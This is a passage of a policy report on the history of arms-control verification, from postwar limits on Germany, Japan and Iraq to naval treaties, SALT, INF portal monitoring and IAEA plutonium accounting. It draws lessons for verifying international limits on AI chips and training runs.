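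The American lecturers of 1944 drew a harsher conclusion, as did a study from the same year that Will quotes. According to the study, inspectors could not get reliable information from a hostile government without "a complete and prolonged military occupation". That seems too strong, since in 1921 Germany destroyed most of its declared weapons under the threat of occupation. The claim is more convincing for secret research, which inspectors rarely found.

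Tanner also argues that the settlement failed more because the Allies never disarmed themselves, as the treaty had implied they would, than because they had forced Germany to disarm. This gave Germans a grievance that many people in Britain and America came to share. Uniformed foreign officers with a right to enter any building constantly reminded Germans of it, and Tanner concludes that the resentment eventually harmed the Allies more than disarmament had helped them. A limit on AI that bound both the United States and China would at least avoid this problem, though a treaty they imposed on everyone else might not. After 1954 West Germany's neighbours also placed limits on its weapons, but this time as its allies.

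## West Germany, Japan and Iraq: three later limits on defeated states

In 1954 the Western allies wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, and France wanted a guarantee that those soldiers would never threaten it. After the French parliament shelved a plan to put the soldiers in a joint European army, West Germany joined NATO and the Western European Union (WEU), a defence pact of seven states, and accepted limits on what its factories could make. The limits are in Protocol III of the modified Brussels Treaty, which the governments signed that October.

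Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, promised that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. A second list covered long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships over 3,000 tons and submarines over 350 tons. In a chapter of Tanner's *From Versailles to Baghdad*, Dankward Gerhold points out that West Germany could still own the weapons it could not make. It would have to get them from its allies, who could then control the supply. West Germany gave up the right to own nuclear weapons in 1975, when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

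The words "on its territory" left a gap for weapons work abroad. In 1957 France and West Germany secretly agreed to cooperate on weapons, including atomic ones, and the French defence minister invited German researchers to work in France. According to CVCE's *Armaments control*, a short history from a Luxembourg research centre, the WEU learned of this only afterwards. Charles de Gaulle dropped the nuclear part when he returned to power in 1958.

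### The Armaments Control Agency

The WEU's Armaments Control Agency, based in Paris, checked that West Germany was not making the banned weapons and that all members kept their stocks of other major weapons on the European mainland within agreed levels. It had a staff of 52, about 20 of them weapons experts.

Each year the agency sent every member a questionnaire about its weapons, production plans, imports, exports and defence budget. Its staff compared the answers with NATO's figures, national budgets, trade journals and advertisements. Teams of three inspectors then visited depots, military units and factories, usually after giving at least five working days' notice. They could question managers, copy documents and enter production areas. They also visited firms that could have made weapons but did not, which was a form of capacity monitoring.

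This system had large gaps. Britain's home territory was outside the agency's remit, and Britain restricted access to its depots in mainland Europe by calling them NATO facilities. France refused to let inspectors see its nuclear weapons. Edward Heath, then a British minister, told parliament that surprise inspections of private factories needed a proper legal basis, which a 1957 convention would provide (Hansard (1961)). France never ratified the convention. If the agency suspected an unlisted factory, its director had to approach the government concerned and could then order only a visit. The agency could not carry out a full inspection until the factory was listed.

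Inspections were also rare. The agency carried out 22 in West Germany in 1962, six of them at missile depots or missile units (Hansard (1963)). Between 1968 and 1973 it averaged about 70 a year across all seven members, whereas Allied inspectors had made about 10,000 visits a year in Germany alone in the early 1920s. A former director of the agency, Admiral Cantù, thought that inspectors could judge a factory's output accurately only after returning for several years, because output also rose and fell for innocent reasons, such as changes in the price of raw materials. Inspectors estimating a fab's output from its capacity would have a similar problem, because the share of chips that work changes as a production line matures.

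The British government told parliament in 1960 that the agency had found no forbidden production in West Germany (Hansard (1960)). By then the conventional limits were already loosening. West Germany had made three requests for changes by the end of 1959, and the WEU had amended the treaty to let it make guided anti-tank missiles (Hansard (1959)). According to Gerhold, German naval officers also left a letter describing a larger mission for the navy on a desk at NATO headquarters, pretending to have forgotten it. About a month later it came back with the supreme commander's signature, and after difficult negotiations the WEU raised the ceiling on the size of the German fleet.

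In the 1970s German shipyards lost export orders to neighbouring countries because of the limits, and the government began to press to have them removed. The WEU ended the naval limits in 1980 and the remaining limits on making conventional weapons in 1984, and agreed to stop checking conventional stocks by 1986. It kept the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The agency itself was one obstacle to ending the limits sooner, because members had to find other work to justify its staff's salaries.

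West Germany rearmed, but with its allies' approval and without making the weapons they feared most. A few dozen announced visits a year could hardly have stopped a determined government. Gerhold thinks the system worked because West Germany wanted to show that it was complying. CVCE credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, and says most disputes within the agency were between France and Britain. Light monitoring seems to have been enough to reassure governments that were already allies, but it is much less likely to be enough for the United States and China.

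### Japan without a control regime

Japan's industry at first faced far stricter controls than West Germany's ever did. In September 1945 the American-led occupation banned the production of weapons, warships and all aircraft, including civilian ones. It ordered makers of steel, chemicals, machine tools and other goods to preserve their plants and records for inspection. It also banned research on large-scale uranium enrichment and destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear research.

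But the peace treaty of 1951 neither limited Japan's weapons nor provided for inspections. Takako Ueta, who wrote the chapter on Japan in Tanner's volume, attributes this mainly to the Cold War. After the Communist victory in China and the outbreak of war in Korea, the United States wanted Japan as an armed ally and wanted to keep its bases there. Australia had asked for limits on the size and weapons of Japan's forces, supervision of its munitions imports, and the destruction of shipyards Japan did not need in peacetime. Australia and New Zealand accepted a defence pact with the United States instead.

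The United States then had trouble persuading Japan to rearm. When the American envoy John Foster Dulles pressed the prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, in January 1951, Yoshida replied that rearmament would make an independent economy impossible. His foreign ministry added that it would cause social unrest and that Japan's neighbours still feared Japanese aggression. Japan did go on to build up its Self-Defence Forces, which grew out of a police reserve that the occupation had set up in 1950, but it limited them in several ways:

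- Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war and the maintenance of "war potential". Governments have taken this to allow the minimum force needed for self-defence, but not intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers or offensive aircraft carriers.
- From 1967 the government followed a policy of not possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons.
- It restricted arms exports from 1967, and more tightly from 1976.
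- It kept military spending below 1% of national output until 1987, and in the next three years the share never rose above 1.013%.

Ueta says that American protection made this restraint possible, and also points to a deep public dislike of military solutions. The spending limit of 1% of national output still allowed much larger forces over time, because the economy was growing fast. The limits were mostly Japan's own policies, so later governments could change them. In 2022 the government decided to raise defence spending to about 2% of national output by 2027.

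Japan is a strong counterexample to the claim that only capacity monitoring prevents rearmament. It had steelworks, shipyards and engineers, which France had called "war potential" in the 1920s, and for decades it chose not to make full military use of them. But it also faced some outside checks. American forces stationed in Japan would probably have noticed a large secret build-up, and international inspectors checked its nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty after Japan joined in 1976.

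The case provides much less evidence about whether limits can be verified without monitoring capacity, because the peace treaty set no limit to verify. Australia accepted protection from the United States instead of evidence about Japan. No country is strong enough to offer the United States or China similar protection from the other.

### Disarming Iraq

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the United Nations Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range over 150 kilometres. It also covered the factories and laboratories used to develop and make them, including dual-use equipment, but did not limit Iraq's conventional army. The new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for chemical weapons, biological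 weapons and missiles, and the IAEA for the nuclear programme.

Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview staff, copy documents, take samples and photograph sites from the air. In 1991 they carried out 23 missions and covered about 120 sites. Johan Molander, a participant who wrote the chapter on Iraq in Tanner's volume, describes how these powers worked that June. Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a barracks where trucks were carrying equipment for enriching uranium. The trucks had gone by the time the inspectors got in. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York directed the team to their new location, where guards fired warning shots as the inspectors pursued the trucks. Iraq eventually admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

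Access, an informant and the threat of force all contributed to this success. The informant had explained satellite photographs and test results that nobody had understood, and the threat of force made Iraq more willing to cooperate. The inspectors also found a nuclear programme far more advanced than foreign governments had imagined.

UNSCOM's rules required the destruction or removal of every banned weapon and all equipment designed specifically to make such weapons. Iraq could ask to keep general-purpose machines for permitted work. UNSCOM decided case by case and specially monitored anything it approved. In early 1992 Iraq refused to destroy a long list of expensive missile-making equipment, much of which it could not replace. It agreed in March, after American warships moved in the Gulf.

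Resolution 715, which the Security Council adopted in October 1991, set up permanent monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding. Iraq had to declare sites, equipment and materials that could serve a banned programme, even those in civilian use. Inspectors later tagged important machines, put cameras in factories and tracked imports of dual-use goods. Iraq did not formally accept the resolution until November 1993. Researchers now propose a similar system for AI chips, with a register of equipment, remote sensors and checks on new supplies.

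### What the inspectors missed

Iraq's first declarations in 1991 left out two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed the undeclared weapons that summer. It also declared only laboratory research on VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent. After inspectors found evidence of much more, it admitted in 1996 to making 3.9 tonnes, according to *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the inspection body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

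The worst failure was over Iraq's biological programme. Between 1992 and 1994, Iraq expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that it passed off as a factory for pesticides and protein. It installed new fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow, and built space for others ten times as large. Yet Molander wrote in 1992 that people tended to exaggerate Iraq's biological capabilities and that the war had completely destroyed the main facilities. Inspectors became suspicious partly because Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted the weapons programme in 1995, and the plant was demolished under UN supervision a year later.

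UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) nevertheless concludes that monitoring "essentially ensured" that Iraq did not revive banned programmes while inspectors were there. This is too generous for the early years, although Iraq did much of its expansion of Al Hakam before the monitoring system was fully working. Al Hakam also shows that access to a dual-use factory is not enough if inspectors don't know what it is for. Import records helped because they could reveal that Iraq's supplies didn't match its stated needs.

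Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not arrive until November 2002. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that in two months they and the IAEA carried out more than 350 inspections and found no banned weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

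### What Iraq had rebuilt

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with access to captured officials and documents, then investigated the programmes. In its 2004 findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent*, it judged that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and it thought Iraq had tried to preserve its biological programme until about the end of 1995 and then abandoned it. These findings should be read with some caution because many witnesses feared prosecution and looters had stripped some sites.

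Iraq could have rebuilt some programmes quickly. The Survey Group estimated that by 2003 Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, made significant quantities of nerve agent within two years if it imported the ingredients, and set up an elementary biological programme in a few weeks or months. Monitoring may have shortened some of these times. It led Iraq to set up a national system for controlling important dual-use equipment, which would also have helped the government find machines for a weapons programme.

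The years after 1998 are the most useful for judging what monitoring achieved. Inspectors were absent for almost four years, and Iraq was earning billions of dollars outside UN controls, but it did not restart its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The Survey Group mainly attributes this to Saddam's wish to end UN economic sanctions before rebuilding. Inspections also contributed by removing plants and equipment that were hard to replace under sanctions. The Survey Group also found that until the end of 1998, monitoring had made secret use of dual-use biological plants "complicated and risk laden".

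Missiles were an exception. Iraq could lawfully make missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so it kept its engineers and many of its factories at work. After the inspectors left, it sped up its missile projects and planned ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. It imported at least 380 rocket engines, apparently more than its declared missile needed at the time. None of the longer-range designs reached production, but Iraq had already supplied its army with another missile, the Al Samud II, when the UN banned it in February 2003. Iraq had destroyed only some of these missiles when the inspectors withdrew again. A compute threshold would create a similar situation, because companies would keep skilled staff and large data centres for work just below the limit.

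Iraq also struggled to prove that it no longer had weapons, because it had destroyed many of them secretly and inspectors could not confirm how many there had been or whether any remained. Its admissions in 1995 gave inspectors even more reason to doubt its word. Governments were also slow to accept reassuring findings. Molander says that those supplying intelligence readily accepted discoveries of new programmes, but tended to keep their own estimates when inspectors found nothing. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's weapons investigation, told the US Senate in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war (Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004)).

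Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to certify the destruction of broken chips, which would reduce this problem for AI. But an honest government that had lost its records, or scrapped chips before the treaty began, might still look guilty.

Weak political support does not explain all of UNSCOM's problems. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, attributes them to weak support and praises UNSCOM's methods, but UNSCOM misjudged the biological programme in 1991 and 1992, when it had strong backing. Support did matter, since the inspectors could not return until the Security Council and the threat of war forced Iraq to admit them.

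### Comparing the three cases

| | What outsiders monitored | For how long | Whether rearmament followed | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **West Germany** | Weapons stocks and some factories, through questionnaires and announced visits | Conventional weapons from 1955 until the mid-1980s; checks on atomic, biological and chemical weapons continued | Yes, in conventional weapons, with allied approval; no known production of the three banned types | NATO membership, American protection and a wish to regain trust |
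| **Japan** | Industry during the occupation; under the peace treaty, nothing | 1945 to 1952 | Limited forces for decades; a larger build-up since 2022 | The constitution, public opinion and American protection |
| **Iraq** | Weapons, factories, dual-use equipment and imports | 1991 to 1998, and 2002 to 2003 | No nuclear or chemical revival; biological work until about 1995; missiles above the limit after 1998 | Sanctions, air strikes and fear of invasion |

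The table doesn't show whether monitoring reduces cheating, encourages it or makes little difference. The victors monitored Iraq closely because they expected it to cheat, and left Japan alone because they wanted it to rearm. West Germany and Japan also depended on American protection and hosted American troops, so the cases can't show how either would have behaved without that protection and those troops. In Iraq, sanctions continued after inspections stopped, so the effect of sanctions is easier to see than the effect of monitoring.

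All three countries had also lost a war. In the conclusion to Tanner's volume, Serge Sur argues that disarmament lasts only if it seems compatible with the security of the countries it restricts, and that defeated states have to accept someone else's judgement of what their security requires. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would each judge their own security needs, which might make the limits last longer. But neither is likely to give foreign inspectors the access that Iraq had to give. These cases also don't show whether counting finished weapons would be enough, because the inspectors in West Germany and Iraq checked factories as well.

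## Warships and missiles: limits that counted weapons

The governments that limited battleships in 1922 and nuclear missiles in 1972 bargained roughly as equals, and none would have accepted the inspectors that Germany and Iraq had to admit. They counted each other's finished weapons from outside and did not monitor the factories. Both agreements worked fairly well, so they are the best evidence against the claim that monitors must always watch productive capacity.

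### Battleships

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build warships that none of them could easily afford. It capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
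| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five powers also agreed to scrap dozens of ships, some of them unfinished, and to build almost no new capital ships for ten years.

Each government had to tell the others the displacement and main dimensions of any replacement ship. None had a right to check the figures, though they hardly needed one. A battleship took three or four years to build, and only a few yards had a slipway long enough. It also required armour plate and gun turrets from specialised factories, a great deal of public money and a crew of more than a thousand. Naval attachés, newspapers and spies could follow most of this, and a rival that noticed a new hull had years to start building its own.

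Governments cheated on the weight of their ships, because an observer on the quay can count ships but can't weigh them. No evidence has emerged that anyone built a secret battleship while the treaty was in force. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each, but several Japanese and Italian cruisers displaced more than 11,000. The British discovered that one of them, the Italian *Gorizia*, was overweight when it came into their dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The extra weight allowed better armour or machinery, but it didn't upset the balance between the fleets.

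Japan also prepared to exceed the limits while still complying with them. In the 1930s it built three submarine support ships that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers, and it converted all three between 1940 and 1942. Foreign observers could see these ships, but a count of carriers would not have included them.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships but not the capacity of shipyards to build them. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 the naval yard at Kure began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens of rope matting. The United States did not confirm the size of the ship's guns until after the war. So battleships had been easy to monitor partly because their builders had not tried very hard to hide them.

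Monitoring the shipyards would probably have added little, because Japan's rivals already had plenty of warning. Japan announced that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty seven years before it attacked Pearl Harbor. Leaving shipyards unrestricted also favoured the country with the most industry. The United States completed ten new battleships between 1941 and 1944, while Japan completed two. But as with German rearmament, governments were slow to act on the warning. The Americans had started building late, and in December 1941 Japan had the stronger fleet in the Pacific.

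### Silos and submarines

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of silos and submarine tubes for launching long-range nuclear missiles. The freeze left the Americans with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviets with about 1,618, and allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine tubes.

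Each side counted the other's weapons by national technical means, mainly photographs from its own satellites. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to dig and needs roads, fences and cables. Missile submarines came from a small number of yards and had to enter open water. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. However, the Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that they didn't specify what would count as interference. Both governments would have run the satellites anyway to gather intelligence.

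The agreement did not limit missiles in storage. Satellites could not photograph missiles inside a warehouse, and a count that neither side could check would have caused repeated disputes. Limiting stored missiles also seemed unnecessary. A stored missile was of little use without a launcher, and reloading a silo during a nuclear war would have been slow and dangerous, so the number of launchers limited how many missiles a country could fire at once. This reasoning depended on reloading staying slow, so SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never formally entered into force, banned both rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites.

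American officials in the 1970s considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. SALT met that standard for launchers, but the launcher limit did not cover warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union were fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing while launcher numbers were frozen. Better algorithms could similarly weaken a compute limit by letting developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute.

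### A permitted missile that resembled a banned one

Mobile missiles weakened the link between the number of launchers and the number of missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which could reach Western Europe, travelled on a large truck that could be hidden in a forest or a shed. Crews could also reload the truck, so the number of trucks no longer limited the number of missiles ready for use.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. A complete ban is usually easier to check than a ceiling, because a single sighting proves a violation. But the Soviet Union planned to keep making the SS-25, a longer-range mobile missile, at the Votkinsk factory in the Urals, which had also assembled the SS-20.

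The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the American side's work, their first stages looked alike, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the factory in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but the stages were hidden inside a closed canister, and the second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres (2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25). Satellites could photograph a railcar leaving Votkinsk but couldn't show which missile it held.

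The negotiators settled on portal monitoring, which is permanent inspection of everything that leaves a factory gate. The Americans who lived beside the Votkinsk plant could watch it day and night but could not go inside. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set out their procedure:

1. The plant could have one main gate for large shipments and no more than two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. They could also patrol the perimeter.
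2. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the gate, the Soviet side had to declare whether it contained a missile or missile stage at least as big as a banned one.
3. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant. They had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20.
4. If a vehicle was big enough but the Soviets said it held no such missile, the inspectors looked inside. The Soviets had to prove that any large container or covered object was harmless.
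5. If the Soviets declared a missile, the inspectors could weigh and measure its canister and take an X-ray image of the contents.
6. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister of their choice opened. The missile stayed inside while they checked the length and diameter of its stages.

The openings would have been a modest deterrent without the X-rays. If n missiles leave in a year, k of them are banned, and inspectors open eight canisters at random, the chance of finding at least one banned missile is

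P = 1 − C(n − k, 8) / C(n, 8)

where C(n, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight canisters from n. If 50 missiles left in a year and five were SS-20s, the chance would be about 60%. With one SS-20 among the 50, it would be only 16%. X-raying every canister would close most of that gap.

The Soviet Union could send inspectors to a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty gave the Soviets this site for reciprocity. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant. The Federation of American Scientists describes Soviet inspectors using a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether large cargo was bigger than the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

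CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, took longer. The first inspectors arrived in July 1988, but American technicians did not install the last of the equipment until January 1990. Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the images. On 1 March they declared a missile but refused to let it be scanned, and the Americans kept watch over the railcar for eight days. On 9 March, after the inspectors had looked inside the canister, the Soviets removed the railcar and sent out two more missiles that the Americans had measured but not scanned. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US secretary of state protested and that experts from both governments settled the dispute at the plant within weeks. The treaty clearly entitled the Americans to use the machine, but for most of two years they relied on measurements and a few opened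 canisters.

The Americans monitored the factory at Votkinsk because it made missiles that resembled the banned ones. If the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling such missiles after the treaty's second year, both sides would lose their right to monitor factory gates, even though the factories would still be standing. The treaty did not limit how many SS-25s Votkinsk could make. The inspectors were still counting finished weapons, but they did so at the factory gate, the last point where the weapons were easy to find.

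### Counting mobile missiles at the gate

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 went further and limited the long-range missiles themselves. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives a ceiling for each side of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 1,100 of those warheads on mobile land-based missiles. START I also capped stored missiles for mobile launchers at 250, but set no similar cap on spare missiles for silos. Stored mobile missiles mattered because crews could load a spare onto a truck out of sight.

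A ceiling on stored missiles needs an accurate count, and the United States didn't know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already made. Continuous monitoring at the factories would at least record every new one. *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, says the monitoring was meant to guard against a breakout with missiles designed to be very hard to find. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, escorts had to give at least 30 minutes' warning before a covered object big enough to be a restricted missile reached the gate. Monitors could not use X-rays under START I, but they recorded the unique identifier each missile carried so that inspectors elsewhere could recognise it later.

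The United States began monitoring at Votkinsk under START I in January 1995. It also monitored a missile factory at Pavlohrad, Ukraine, until May of that year. Russia had the right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, until April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile assembled there. After INF monitoring ended a month later, Americans were still stationed at Votkinsk but no Russian monitors were working in the United States, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

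Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the systems used to verify the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START I. Those systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is a good record, though it would not include undiscovered violations.

The best-known violation came after the INF inspections had ended. From 2014 the US government accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and to shorter distances from a truck, so each test looked lawful on its own. Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk would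 not have caught this missile, because another company made it elsewhere. American intelligence did detect it, but the United States could not make Russia give it up.

### The end of portal monitoring and of New START

New START had no portal monitoring. The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons for the treaty's lighter inspection rules. Both governments wanted a cheaper and simpler system, and relations had improved since the Cold War. The United States had also counted Russian missiles for fifteen years and worried much less about hidden ones, because anything Russia had concealed before START I would by then be old and probably badly maintained. New START set no separate limit on mobile missiles, and Russia had little reason to keep admitting monitors to Votkinsk when it had no equivalent monitoring site in the United States.

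Some monitoring of production continued. Russia still had to give notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, and missiles still carried unique identifiers. In the treaty's first eleven months, the Americans carried out 16 inspections and the Russians 17. A long period of close monitoring had made lighter monitoring acceptable, but only because missiles age and a country can't secretly copy them.

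New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped the required data exchanges, although both sides said they were still observing the limits (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). The treaty, which could be extended only once and already had been, expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally, calling New START a bad deal that was being "grossly violated". His government wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to join talks while its arsenal was much smaller (Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026)). In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported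 that the two governments were not discussing a replacement.

New START ended because Russia withdrew its cooperation during the war in Ukraine and the United States no longer thought a treaty without China served its interests, not because counting weapons had become impossible.

### Data centres and model files

These cases suggest that counting finished weapons works when they are large, easy to tell from permitted objects and slow to replace. Negotiators turned to factories when mobile missiles stopped meeting those conditions. The table applies the same conditions to AI, using an H100 chip as the unit.

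| | Visible from outside | Easy to tell from permitted objects | Time to replace or add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleship** | Yes | Yes, apart from its exact weight | Three or four years |
| **Missile silo** | Yes | Yes | Many months |
| **Mobile missile** | Only in the open | No, if a permitted missile looks similar | Short, if a factory is already making them |
| **Data centre with a million H100s** | Yes | No, because its use is hidden | A year or more |
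| **Cluster of 1,000 H100s** | Probably not | No | Weeks, if the owner has the chips |
| **Model file** | No | No | Less than an hour to copy |

A model file meets none of the three conditions. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) similarly consider verification of military AI difficult, as it is for any capability based on software. They suggest that states could accept intrusive inspections, regulate physical features that outsiders can see, or restrict computing hardware. The success of the naval treaty and SALT is therefore poor evidence that governments could verify a limit on AI by looking for forbidden models.

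A very large data centre is more like a silo, because a building project of that size is hard to hide. A million H100s, with their servers and cooling, need more than a gigawatt of power. Chips in a warehouse are like missiles in storage, since they can't train anything without power, cooling and fast connections. If an agreement set its threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes a million H100s about a month, satellites might provide much of the evidence about where a training run that large could happen.

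A thousand chips would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. They need only a megawatt or two, which many ordinary industrial buildings can supply, so a cluster of that size would be easier to hide, more like a mobile missile than a warship. A monitor would have good reason to count chips as they leave the factory, as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. Whether chip factories need to be monitored therefore depends partly on how low governments set the limits on AI.

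The comparison with silos no longer holds once a data centre is running. A silo has no peaceful use, so counting silos was enough to check whether a country was complying with SALT. Counting data centres would be enough only if the agreement capped data centres or chips rather than training.

Small errors also matter more with AI, because one forbidden model could be enough to do serious harm. The Americans could accept a small chance of missing an extra SS-20, since one more missile would have made little difference to the military balance. Portal monitoring would not help much at a data centre, because someone can send a model out over a cable. It suits chip factories better, since chips have to leave as physical goods.

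Baker is cautiously optimistic about monitoring large-scale AI training. He notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could extend quickly if they became willing to. The superpowers took sixteen years to get from satellite monitoring under SALT to inspectors at a factory gate, and they could take that long because the weapons they were counting changed slowly.

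## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: monitoring dual-use plants

Unlike missiles, enrichment plants, pesticide factories and vaccine factories have peaceful uses, but they can also help make weapons. Governments have tried to stop other states from using them for weapons while letting the plants keep operating, and most proposals for AI chips have a similar aim. Governments have done fairly well with nuclear plants, less well with chemical ones and badly with biological ones.

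The nuclear system is the most developed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and run reactors. In return they declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks the declarations through measurements and inspections known as safeguards.

### Accounting for plutonium

Safeguards begin with material accountancy, which means checking that measured inputs, outputs and stocks add up. The IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF, over a period as

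MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg. According to its records, it should have 220 kg left. If the staff measure only 215 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg.

A 5 kg gap in the accounts doesn't necessarily mean that someone has stolen plutonium. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and measurements of powders and liquids always contain some error. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large for error to explain, and whether it could matter. To judge whether it could matter, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

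If inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg and will accept a false alarm in 5% of years, the standard deviation of their total measurement error can be at most

8 / (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 2.4 kg

That is 0.3% of the plutonium the factory receives in a year. Larger plants are harder to monitor. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and 0.3% of that is 24 kg, or three significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design.

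Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium. Where nuclear material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and investigates any discrepancy. Inspectors could count chips with serial numbers the same way, without having to argue about measurement error. But a state can cheat on item counts too. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site during an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. An owner of AI chips could try both, so inspectors might have to visit several data centres at once and test whether the chips work.

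### How soon inspectors must notice

The IAEA bases the timing of its checks on how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state has already prepared everything else.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | IAEA's traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
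| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the IAEA's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The goal for metal falls short of this, because a state that took the metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one.

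Declared AI chips raise the same problem. A forbidden training run might take only 30 days, and the chips would still be in their racks afterwards. The 90-day updates to chip lists in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would help inspectors notice missing chips but not a forbidden run. To detect a run, inspectors would need nearly continuous monitoring.

### Iraq's accurate accounts

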